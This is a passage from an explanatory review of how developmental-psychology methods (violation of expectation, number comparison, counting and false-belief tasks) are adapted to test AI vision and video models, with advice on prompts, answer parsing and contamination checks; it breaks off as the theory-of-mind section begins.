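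Other changes affected scores far more. In the vocabulary task, the model matches a word to one of four pictures. Qwen 0.8B, the smallest of the five models, scored 71.8% with the plain prompt, 84.1% with a prompt that combined a clearer layout with several kinds of help, and 48.2% when told to reason step by step. Small models like this one often used up their word limit on reasoning and never gave an answer that the scoring program could read. But on the mathematics task, the step-by-step instruction raised the same model's score from 29.6% to 57.0%. Good prompts also did not carry over between models. Telling a model that it was an expert raised one model's score on pattern puzzles by 12.7 points but lowered the score of a smaller model from the same family by 20.3 points.

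Tan and colleagues used the same minimal prompt for every model, largely because it gave the best worst-case accuracy on four of the six tasks. This is reasonable for comparing models under equal conditions, but to test whether a particular model has an ability at all, it would be fairer to choose the best prompt for that model, using practice items that don't count towards the score. Their main test also resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels and capped the length of answers, and they acknowledge that different settings might have helped some models.

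A failure is more convincing when it persists under every prompt. In the mental rotation task, the model has to tell a rotated shape from its mirror image. After Tan and colleagues shuffled the answers to cancel any preference for a position, none of the prompts reliably raised the small models above chance. Li and colleagues dealt with the same bias by asking each question several times, reordering the options so that every answer appeared in every position.

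The program that reads the answers can also cause failures. When Li and colleagues accepted only replies that exactly matched an option, they could not classify 53% of the replies. Combining templates with language-model judges cut this to 6.5%. Because they counted unreadable replies as wrong, exact matching would have marked more than half of all replies as errors, whatever answer they contained.

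### Checking for answers the model already has

A model may have seen classic experiments in training, so a tester can reword them. For *BabyReasoningBench*, GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each experiment and then ten variants. Rewording makes memorised sentences less useful, but a model that has learned how false-belief stories usually end can still apply that ending to new characters. A better check is to alter the story so that the usual answer is wrong.

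The LEVANTE items are public, and Tan and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them, but they don't consider this critical because their conclusions don't centre on absolute scores. Hu and Frank similarly defend their own tests by saying that they were interested in the difference between two methods and had no strong reason to expect memorisation to favour one. Neither defence works for a profile of a model's abilities, which depends on the scores themselves. The most direct check is to write new items with the same structure after the model's training cutoff, keep them private and see whether the model scores lower on them.

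A quick way to check a visual test is to remove the pictures. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five recent models from different companies, given only the text, correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the open model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option question about volume whose layout never changed. A high score without the picture could come from general knowledge, a giveaway in the wording or memory of the test, and in any of these cases the question isn't testing vision.

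A model may also miss a pattern that later models will find. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends training a model on part of the test's text, without images, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, this raised a small model's score by 17.9 points. The designers then removed the most easily exploited questions, and the score of a model trained for the task but not shown the images fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

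### A checklist for published tests

Test designers should be as suspicious of the answer key as they are of the model. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer a sample of questions from nine AI tests, and the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. Many of the questions concerned irony, humour or morality, so agreement should be higher on a test about hidden objects, but its designers still need to check. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* also recommends giving people and machines the same trials as far as possible.

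A reader judging a published result can ask:

- What contrast is the test about, and does each item have a partner with the opposite answer?
- Does the score count items or pairs, and what would guessing get?
- Can the model handle the answer format on an easy item that doesn't need the ability?
- What image size and answer length did the testers allow, and how many replies could they not read?
- How many prompts did they try, and did they pick the winner using separate items?
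- What does the model score without the picture or the story?
- Were the items online before the model's training data ended?
- Did people take the same items, how old were they, and did they agree with the answer key?
- Which version of the model took the test, when, and on how many items?

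## Testing understanding of objects and physical events

Four-month-olds can't answer questions, so psychologists study what they know about objects with a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant an impossible event and a matched possible one. If the infant reacts more strongly to the impossible event, usually by looking longer, they infer that the infant expected something else. AI researchers have adapted the method for models that predict video by measuring prediction error and treating a larger error as the stronger reaction.

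### Two experiments with infants

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, introduced an experiment with a screen that swings back and forth like a drawbridge. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated it with younger infants, as follows:

1. The infant saw a yellow box standing behind the screen, which lay flat.
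2. The experimenters took the box away and swung the screen through a full 180 degrees, over and over, until the infant's looking time had fallen by at least half or nine trials had passed. Psychologists call this familiarisation phase habituation.
3. The box went back behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 112 degrees, where it would touch the box, and came down again.
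4. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees. It then swung back to reveal the box standing where it had been. (An experimenter had secretly lowered the box on a platform.)

The infants saw the two events alternately, up to four times each, while observers who couldn't see the events timed their looking. Twelve infants of about four and a half months looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7 seconds. Baillargeon concluded that they knew the box was still there and that the screen could not pass through it. Infants who thought the box had ceased to exist should have looked longer at the possible event, because its 112-degree swing was new and the 180-degree swing was already familiar.

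Spelke's best-known version, which her group published in 1992, uses a falling ball. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) describes the experiment. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it resting on the floor of a small stage. Once they lost interest, the experimenters placed a solid shelf above the floor, dropped the ball behind the screen again and removed the screen. The ball was now either on the shelf or on the floor below it, which it could have reached only by passing through the shelf. The infants looked longer at the ball on the floor, even though they had seen it there many times. Infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a rolling ball appeared on the far side of a barrier.

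Infants don't react this way to every impossible event. When the screen came away to show the ball hanging in mid-air, four-month-olds looked no longer than when it rested on a surface. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) describes a related study of rolling balls, in which six-month-olds tended to look longer at the possible outcome because the ball's position was new to them. Infants thus seem to expect objects to follow connected, unobstructed paths before they expect them to fall or keep moving.

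### The objection that infants react to novelty

Looking time can reflect interest in anything, and infants might enjoy watching a screen swing further. So Baillargeon showed another twelve infants the same two swings without the box. They looked at both for about equally long, 15.1 seconds for the long swing and 16.2 seconds for the short one. The 1985 study kept a box in view but moved it to one side, out of the screen's path, and infants again had no overall preference. Spelke's group showed control infants the same final scenes after physically possible events.

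A preference for the familiar is harder to rule out. Infants sometimes look longer at something they have only partly taken in, and the impossible event in the screen experiment contains the familiar swing. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested this by habituating each of 36 infants to one of three events: the long swing with no block, the short swing stopping at a block, or the long swing apparently passing through a block. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a short swing with no block. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

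Baillargeon's own results are some evidence against this explanation. If infants looked longer because they were still interested in the familiar swing, the effect should be strongest in those who were slow to habituate. But among infants of about three and a half to four months, the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event than the possible one (23.8 seconds compared with 14.7), while the slow habituators showed no reliable difference. Baillargeon divided the infants this way only after finding no effect in the whole group, which would normally be a reason for caution, but a second experiment that replaced the box with a Mr Potato Head toy gave the same pattern.

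Other experiments have failed to find the effect. Bremner and colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen towards a wall, much as Spelke's group had done, but the four-month-olds they tested did not look longer when the ball appeared beyond the wall. There is fairly good evidence that some infants keep track of hidden objects by four months, but whether an experiment detects this ability seems to depend on the details of the display.

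### Measuring surprise in a video model

A video model makes predictions that can turn out wrong, so researchers can measure its errors instead of looking time. Meta's V-JEPA learns by filling in missing parts of videos. One network, the encoder, converts the video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises its content. Another, the predictor, estimates the representation of the missing part from the rest. V-JEPA doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details such as flickering leaves.

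To measure surprise, researchers give the model the first part of a clip, have it predict the representation of the next few frames, and compute the distance between the prediction and the representation of what actually happened. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair of clips as:

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

E is the average prediction error over a clip. The pair counts as correct if S is above zero, so random guessing would score about 50%. "Surprise" here is only a name for this number and implies no feeling.

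For models that assign probabilities to what comes next, surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the screen stopping at the box and 0.05 to it continuing, the surprise is 0.51 if the screen stops and 3.00 if it continues, using natural logarithms. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width σ around its best guess, −log p equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the clip with the larger squared error also has the larger surprise.

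The table works through one pair for a film of the rotating screen. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the clip | Error, possible clip | Error, impossible clip |
|---|---|---|
| Screen rises, box in view | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Screen hides the box | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Screen reaches the box and stops, or carries on | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Screen comes back down | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.27 |

S is 0.27 − 0.23 = 0.04, so the pair counts as correct. But suppose the model is also bad at predicting any sudden stop, and its error when the screen stops is 0.46 instead of 0.26. The average error for the possible clip rises to 0.28, S falls to −0.01, and the pair counts as wrong, even though the model's error still rises when the screen passes through the box. Xu and Cai suspect something similar happened with one real pair. Around the place where the two clips differed, an object moved in the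 possible clip but not in the impossible one, and three of their four models had larger errors for the possible clip.

The novelty objection also applies to models, since an unusual-looking frame can raise the error without breaking any physical rule. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small model of simple simulated environments and tests it by making an object either abruptly change colour or jump to a random place. The model's surprise was consistently higher for frames with a jump than for the same frames without one. The colour change is an imperfect comparison because real objects don't abruptly change colour either.

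### Results from 2022 to 2025

In 2022, Piloto and colleagues presented PLATO, a model inspired by developmental psychology. According to Xu and Cai, PLATO represents a scene as separate objects and learns from visual experience how they should behave. Piloto and colleagues also released Physical Concepts, a set of matched clips that researchers still use. Also that year, Weihs and colleagues released InfLevel, which uses films of real objects to test object permanence, gravity and solidity (the rule that one solid object can't pass through another). They tested models trained to recognise actions, measuring how different from ordinary video the models rated the impossible clips. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produced no evidence that the models understood the events. It therefore remained unclear whether a model could learn from ordinary video how objects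 should behave, without a built-in notion of an object.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA could partly distinguish possible from impossible events. Meta had trained it on about two million videos of people cooking, playing sport and handling things, and the researchers gave it no training on the tests. It picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, 66% in GRASP, another simulated test, and 62% in InfLevel. The researchers also tested untrained copies of the network, because a test may contain cues that any network would pick up. These copies scored 58% on GRASP's questions about whether an object has enough support, so 50% was too low a baseline for those questions. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers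 chose the length of the preceding video separately for each model and property to maximise accuracy.

A smaller V-JEPA had very different strengths and weaknesses from an infant's. On GRASP, it reliably beat untrained networks on gravity (75% against 55%) and inertia (62% against 54%), which very young infants often fail. It did not reliably beat them on solidity, which infants in Baillargeon's and Spelke's studies seemed to understand. The comparison is rough, because the infants saw different displays and the model's advantage on gravity disappeared on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and other object interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn about them.

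They also argue that core knowledge need not be built in. The result shows that a general learning method can acquire some of these expectations, and a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property they considered. But that version saw the same footage repeatedly, processing the equivalent of 30 years of video. A four-month-old has seen far less, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether infants start with such knowledge.

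Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of video from cameras worn by infants and young children. The finished model scored close to 50% on Physical Concepts and only in the mid-50s on IntPhys. These scores don't establish that infants' experience is poor training material, because the model was about a seventh the size of the large V-JEPA and processed about 2.7 million short clips during training, compared with 276.5 million for the larger model.

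IntPhys 2 is a harder successor to IntPhys. Its 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos test the principles that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball should change course only when the brick is there, so two versions are possible and two are impossible. A model that has trouble predicting changes of course, as the model above did with sudden stops, will therefore get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong. Objects also stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera moves away and back.

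Bordes and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2025:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, all difficulty levels | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the original test did not carry over to more realistic scenes. Limited memory may be part of the reason, since these models take in only 16 to 32 frames at a time. If a ball rolled out of sight before those frames began, nothing in the model's input shows that it exists. Memory is an auxiliary demand in a test of whether a model understands solidity, but a robot in a kitchen needs to remember what is behind a cupboard door. Even with a perfect score on IntPhys 2, V-JEPA would still be limited to watching,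 because, as Garrido and colleagues point out, it cannot take an action into account when it predicts what will happen next.

### Why surprise and answers can disagree

Gemini 2.5 Flash and similar models don't produce a prediction error for video, so researchers ask them in words whether a clip is possible. Garrido and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B which of two videos was impossible, and both models scored close to chance. V-JEPA was tested on its prediction error instead, so any difference between its score and theirs may come from the test method as well as the models.

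Answering a test question also takes skills other than the one being tested. Bordes and colleagues found that some models gave different answers to the same prompt and video, even at the setting that should make them most consistent. People first watched ten ordinary clips to get used to the simulation, but models at the time could not process ten videos at once and got longer instructions instead. A model may also fail to perceive the event it has to judge. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* and found that almost all were near chance at telling one path of motion from another. Some tended to judge blue objects to be moving faster than green ones. On still scenes, however, newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% to 100% at comparing sizes, about as well as people.

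Judging whether a single clip is possible is also a different task from comparing two clips. In the invented example, the impossible clip had an average error of 0.27. An ordinary film of a busy street might have an error of 0.35 because so much is going on. The model can rank the two screen clips correctly, but any cut-off low enough to flag the impossible one would also flag the street. Garrido and colleagues got better results on single videos by using the highest error in the clip instead of the average, which makes a brief violation count for more.

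A model can also get the right result on a surprise test for the wrong reason, so a high surprise score is much more convincing when the error is concentrated on the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible in Physical Concepts and measured the error only there. Using an early version of their BabyView model, they compared this local score with the usual score for the whole frame. The two disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The usual score was right for 66 pairs, but in 19 of those the local error was no higher for the impossible clip, so the correct result came from elsewhere in the picture. In another 24 pairs, only the local score was right, because averaging over the whole frame had hidden the difference. For the V-JEPA trained on another set of infants' head-camera videos, accuracy on continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when only the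 local error counted.

Children's looking and actions can also give conflicting evidence of what they know. *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* describes a version of the shelf experiment in which children had to search for the object, and two-year-olds failed to show the knowledge that four-month-olds had seemed to show by looking. Spelke and colleagues also review evidence of the opposite pattern. Infants reach ahead of a moving object as though it will continue smoothly, at an age when their looking times show no such expectation about hidden objects. This suggests that looking is not just an easier test of the same knowledge. The expectations infants show when watching may be partly separate from those that guide their reaching, and the same could be true of models.

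Giving video models and multimodal models the same pairs, without asking questions, is one way to compare them more fairly. IntPhys-X, the test with sound in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, does this.

### Seeing, mapping and acting in late 2026

The models in the 2025 comparisons are now several generations old, and more recent tests cover a wider range of physical tasks. Humanity's Sixth Sense, from Scale Labs and its partner Elorian, tests intuitive visual reasoning with 522 image and video tasks, on which people score 93.1%. On 22 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6%. The margins of error are about four points, so the order of the first two is uncertain, but even the top score is clearly below that of people, by nearly 38 points.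 These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. A model that matched people on this test would be able to see much of what a person sees effortlessly, which is useful for acting in the world, but the test doesn't require it to move anything.

The gap has already closed in one kind of spatial reasoning. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes. Half the score depends on which rooms connect. The scorer divides the number of connections that appear in both the model's plan and the real one by the number that appear in either. If each plan has five connections and they share four, this gives 4/6, or 0.67. The rest of the score depends on how the plans compare on such things as the number of doors and rooms. Andon Labs then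 rescales the total so that random plans get 0 and a perfect plan gets 1.

Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people. GPT-5.5, which was among the three leading models when Andon Labs released the test in May 2026, scores 0.362 on the current leaderboard. Progress in half a year has therefore been fast, though the human score is far from perfect and comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. A model that scores well can work out from photographs how rooms connect, which would help a robot plan a route. But the scoring ignores reflection, so a mirror-image plan gets full marks even though a robot following it would turn the wrong way at every door. A model could therefore do well while confusing left and right, as small models did in the mental rotation task.

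Some newer tests do require action. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and can keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, with credit for partial success, in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

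GPT-6.2 Astra led with an average score of 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Results varied widely between tasks. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and most models played a given melody in full on a toy piano in most attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

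Moravec's paradox would not have predicted this pattern, since Moravec expected tasks like walking and fitting parts together to be hard for machines. The successes are stronger evidence of physical ability than any surprise score, because the model had to choose movements and deal with their consequences. However, they came in simulation, after practice on the same task, and don't establish that a real robot could handle a slippery plate. The failures don't show that the models misunderstand dishes or laundry either, since a model may correctly identify where a plate belongs and still be unable to make the robot grip it.

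## Testing number sense, counting and arithmetic

Someone who correctly says there are three apples on a table may have recognised the number at a glance, estimated it or counted. Developmental psychologists therefore distinguish several abilities that a single test of "number" would mix together: keeping exact track of up to three or four objects, comparing larger sets approximately, counting, understanding conservation of number, and doing arithmetic with written numerals. A model can have some of these and lack others, so each needs its own test.

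### The two number systems

*Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) argues that infants have two separate systems for number. One tracks a few individual objects exactly, and the other, called the approximate number system, estimates the size of larger sets.

Evidence for the exact system includes an experiment in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter hide crackers one at a time in two buckets, then chose a bucket. They chose the larger number when it was 1 against 2 or 2 against 3, but chose at random for 3 against 4, 2 against 4 and 1 against 4. An approximate system should easily distinguish 1 from 4, so the limit seems to be about three objects in a bucket, whatever the ratio. But the infants may not have been choosing by number, since they also preferred one large cracker to two small ones with half its total area. In another task, which controlled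 for the amount of material, 14-month-olds watched objects go into a box and then reached in for them. They searched for the right number when there were one, two or three objects, but when there were four, they took out one and stopped.

Xu and Spelke (2000) tested larger sets in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*. They showed 16 infants displays of either 8 or 16 dots until the infants lost interest, then alternated the two numbers. The infants looked at the new number for an average of 6.2 seconds and the old one for 4.7. Another 16 infants showed no preference when the numbers were 8 and 12. Precision improves with age. Newborns need a ratio of 3:1 to tell two numbers apart, according to *Crossmodal Discrimination of 2 vs. 4 Objects across Touch and Vision*, while infants of about ten months can manage 3:2 and adults 8:7.

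More dots usually means more ink, so infants could succeed without responding to number. If the total area is made equal, each dot in the larger set is smaller, which is also a cue. Xu and Spelke equated the average total area in the first phase and the size and spacing of the dots in the second, so none of these properties alone could explain a preference for the new number.

### Counting, conservation and arithmetic

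Le Corre and Carey (2007) point out that none of the systems found in infants represents exact numbers above four, and that children take a long time to learn how counting works. The standard test is the give-a-number task. In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, an experimenter asks a child to give a puppet one toy car, then raises the number by one after each success and lowers it by one after each failure. A "three-knower" gives three correctly at least two times out of three but can't do the same for four. A child who passes at five is classed as understanding the cardinal principle, which is that the last number word in a count gives the size of the set.

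Researchers could adapt this for a model. *Testing the role of symbols in preschool numeracy* describes an on-screen version in which children press the space bar once for each item they hand over, and another key when they finish. A model with the same two controls would have to keep track of how many items it had given and decide when to stop. A single command to hand over five items would not test this, because the model would only have to write "5".

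In the conservation task with two rows of tokens, a model can answer correctly by counting both rows after one is spread out, without knowing that spreading a row leaves its number the same. To test for that knowledge, a tester could use more tokens than the model can count, tell it that the rows match and then spread one out. The tester would still need the matched trials in which a token is added.

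Infants can do some arithmetic with objects. Xu and Spelke review experiments in which infants saw one object join another behind a screen and expected two, not one or three. Symbolic arithmetic replaces the objects with numerals, as in 47 + 36. People show traces of the approximate system even with numerals. Feigenson and colleagues report that adults are quicker to say which of two digits is larger when the difference between them is greater.

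### A formula for approximate comparison

The usual model assumes that seeing *n* objects produces a noisy impression of their number. The impressions follow a bell curve centred on *n*, with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. The Weber fraction, *w*, measures imprecision, so a smaller value means a sharper sense of number. When someone compares two sets, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of *w*√(n1² + n2²), and the answer is correct unless the noise reverses the sign of the difference. This gives:

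P(correct) = Φ(|n1 − n2| / (w√(n1² + n2²)))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 16 dots against 12, the difference is 4 and the square root is 20, so the formula becomes Φ(0.2/w). Someone with a *w* of 0.15 will be right about 91% of the time, and someone with a *w* of 0.25 about 79%. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the result, so 32 against 24 is equally hard.

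*Individual differences in non-verbal number acuity correlate with maths achievement* (Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson, 2008) reports an average *w* of about 0.11 for adults. At that value, the formula predicts 80% accuracy for 8 against 7. But the estimate depends heavily on the test. *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018) reviews more than 68 experiments and reports values for young adults from under 10% to over 60%. *To what extent is dot comparison an appropriate measure* (Rodríguez and Ferreira, 2023), a study of 517 preschoolers, found that the visual properties of the dots and children's ability to inhibit a response also affected accuracy. Comparing a model's *w* with a child's therefore makes sense only if both saw the same images.

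### Fitting the curve to a model

To fit the formula to a model, a tester shows the model many pairs at different ratios, records its accuracy at each ratio, and finds the *w* that makes those results most probable. Suppose a model is right on 79% of trials with 16 against 12. Its *w* would then be about 0.25, which predicts 96% for 16 against 8. If the model also scores 79% on 16 against 8, its accuracy has not risen with the easier ratio, and its errors probably come from something other than an imprecise sense of number, such as trouble with the answer format.

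The table shows the accuracy that five idealised processes would produce.

| How the model decides | 16 against 12 | 64 against 48 | 64 against 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate comparison, *w* = 0.15 | 91% | 91% | 62% |
| Exact counting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact counting up to 20, guessing beyond | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute difference, with constant noise | 91% | 100% | 91% |
| Always choosing the set on the left | 50% | 50% | 50% |

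*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to a Llama-family model and a Mistral model. They had similar accuracy on the main number comparisons, 78.5% and 74.8%, but only Llama's results followed the ratio between the numbers, while Mistral's depended more on the absolute difference. The fitted Weber fraction was 0.201, with a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.360, so the model could have been more precise than an average adult or much less precise. Mistral also scored exactly 50% when asked which of two written numerals was larger, because it chose by position. Its results are a reason not to infer a human-like number sense from accuracy alone.

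### How far multimodal models can count

In October 2025, *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* reported that even the best model it tested had only modest accuracy when counting up to 20 shapes, and that models struggled when a picture contained several types of shape. A year later, some models could count many more than 20, at least when the objects were dots. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on dots and photographs. They estimated each model's counting range, the largest number of dots up to which it gives the exact answer at least 80% of the time. The table gives results for seven of the models.

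| Model | Counting range for dots (95% interval) | Photos of 2–10 objects, exactly right | Photos of 8–80 objects, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 71.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 65.6% | 25.0% |
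| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 74.4% | 22.0% |

The models had to answer with a single number, but many could reason first. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per answer, and 3,146 for 150 dots. Its range is therefore closer to what a person can count given time than to what a person can see at a glance. Without reasoning, GPT-5 mini's range fell from 7 to 2.

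Jia and colleagues also let the models place numbered tags on the picture, much as children point at each object while counting. The tags show how a count goes wrong. Flash-Lite, for example, tagged 24 of the 25 apples in a photograph once each and answered 24. On crowded photographs, it missed 38.1 of every 100 objects and double-counted only 4.4. Children also skip objects more often than they count them twice. But tagging rarely improved accuracy. On the photographs of 2 to 10 objects, the only clear gain was for Qwen3-VL-32B, from 65.6% to 78.9%. By contrast, the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that multimodal models often match specialised counting systems when told to locate the objects first. The findings may differ because some models point more accurately than others. In Jia and colleagues' study, the models that pointed least accurately tended to count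 less accurately with tags than without them.

Some models also failed a test related to conservation. Flipping a picture left to right doesn't change how many objects are in it, but Flash-Lite gave the same answer for a picture and its mirror image only 36.4% of the time. This test differs slightly from the children's task because the model never saw the picture being flipped and had to count from scratch each time.

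A model can score well on a counting test without being able to count. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a choice of twelve answers for sets of 1 to 100 objects, and Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 84% of the time. The same model was exactly right on only 52% of Jia and colleagues' dot pictures, which had no more than 60 dots. The pictures differed, but Fu and colleagues' test also required less precision. Its larger options were 29, 46, 74 and 100, so a rough estimate was enough to choose between them.

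The study by Fu and colleagues also shows the problem with controlling area. The models did better when the total area was the same for every number, by about 12 percentage points for the weaker group. Keeping the total area constant made each object larger when there were fewer of them. The models may have found larger objects easier to see, or used their size to work out the number.

### What a model represents but cannot say

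In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated where visual counting fails by training a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones on a Go board. The model counted perfectly within both limits. At 50 stones, its accuracy fell to zero, although it already used the word for 50 when counting text. It could still judge whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters, with over 70% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

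Pang and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to detect whether there was a stone at each position. When they added up its detections, they got the right total even for 120 stones. They conclude that the model perceives the quantity but fails to connect it to a number word. The comparison task is good evidence for this. The probe is weaker evidence because the researchers did the adding, so it shows that the model registered each stone but not that it represented how many there were.

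They found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B and argue that more training data alone will not close it. But two Gemini models can count about 150 dots, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless something other than data explains their ability. Neither study can separate the effects of data, model design and hidden reasoning.

### The same set as an image, as coordinates or with code

Pang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B to count up to 20 items, shown either as stones on a small board or as characters in text. Its accuracy stayed above 50% with text, but with images it fell sharply above five stones and was close to zero by fifteen. Its answers about text were often off by exactly one, which suggests a counting procedure with a small fault, while its answers about images were widely scattered, as one would expect from estimation.

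Text is not always easier than pictures. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, asked older open models to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a picture or in a shuffled list of the coordinates of every edge. The models did far better with the picture. Characters in a text are already separate items, but anyone counting shapes from the list must first find which edges join and work out the angles. A fairer test of counting would compare an image of dots with a list giving one pair of coordinates for each of the same dots, but no published study seems to have done this.

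There also seems to be no controlled comparison of visual counting with and without code. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* reports the nearest figure, Google's estimate that running code improves results by 5 to 10 percent across various vision tests, but this figure is not specific to counting. Code would probably make the dot task trivial, since a short program can count separate black shapes on a white background. Success would then be evidence of programming ability, and the model might have no number sense. Overlapping apples in a photograph would be harder to count with code.

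### Weak counting and strong mathematics

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 83.0% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, Jia and colleagues reported that no model in their study gave the exact count for much more than half of the photographs of 8 to 80 objects.

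These results come from different models, so they don't prove that any one model can do research mathematics but can't count apples. The only OpenAI model in the counting study was GPT-5 mini, which is much weaker than Astra and pointed very inaccurately. Astra may well count better, since it scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen.

Such a combination would still be possible, because advanced mathematics and visual counting place different demands on a model. Mathematical problems usually come as text, with the quantities already written as symbols. To count apples, a model has to tell them apart, include each one once and connect the result to a number. In Pang and colleagues' small model, the components most important for counting text and those most important for counting stones did not overlap at all in about 74% of cases.

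In people, too, the link between number sense and mathematics is uncertain. Halberda and colleagues found that people with a sharper approximate number sense had higher mathematics achievement, but Guillaume and Van Rinsveld report a growing number of studies that failed to find a link between number sense and arithmetic. Counting is more likely to be a foundation for arithmetic, since children usually learn number words by applying them to objects. Language models learn numerals largely from text, so they may learn arithmetic without first learning to count what they see. Luo and colleagues' argument does not rule this out. Giving GPT-6 Astra the same photographs, without code, would directly test whether it has this gap in counting.

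## Testing understanding of other people's beliefs and goals

Someone who knows where the chocolate is can usually predict where a hungry friend will look for it without thinking about the friend's mind. But if the friend is mistaken about where the chocolate is, its real location leads to the wrong prediction. Bloom and German (2000) use a similar example to explain why psychologists prefer to use false beliefs when they test children's "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people.

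### The false-belief task and its controls

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the classic false-belief task in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is away. The child being tested must predict where Maxi will look for it. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that none of the three-year-olds passed, and that children began to answer correctly between the ages of four and six.

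Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, acted out a similar story with two dolls:

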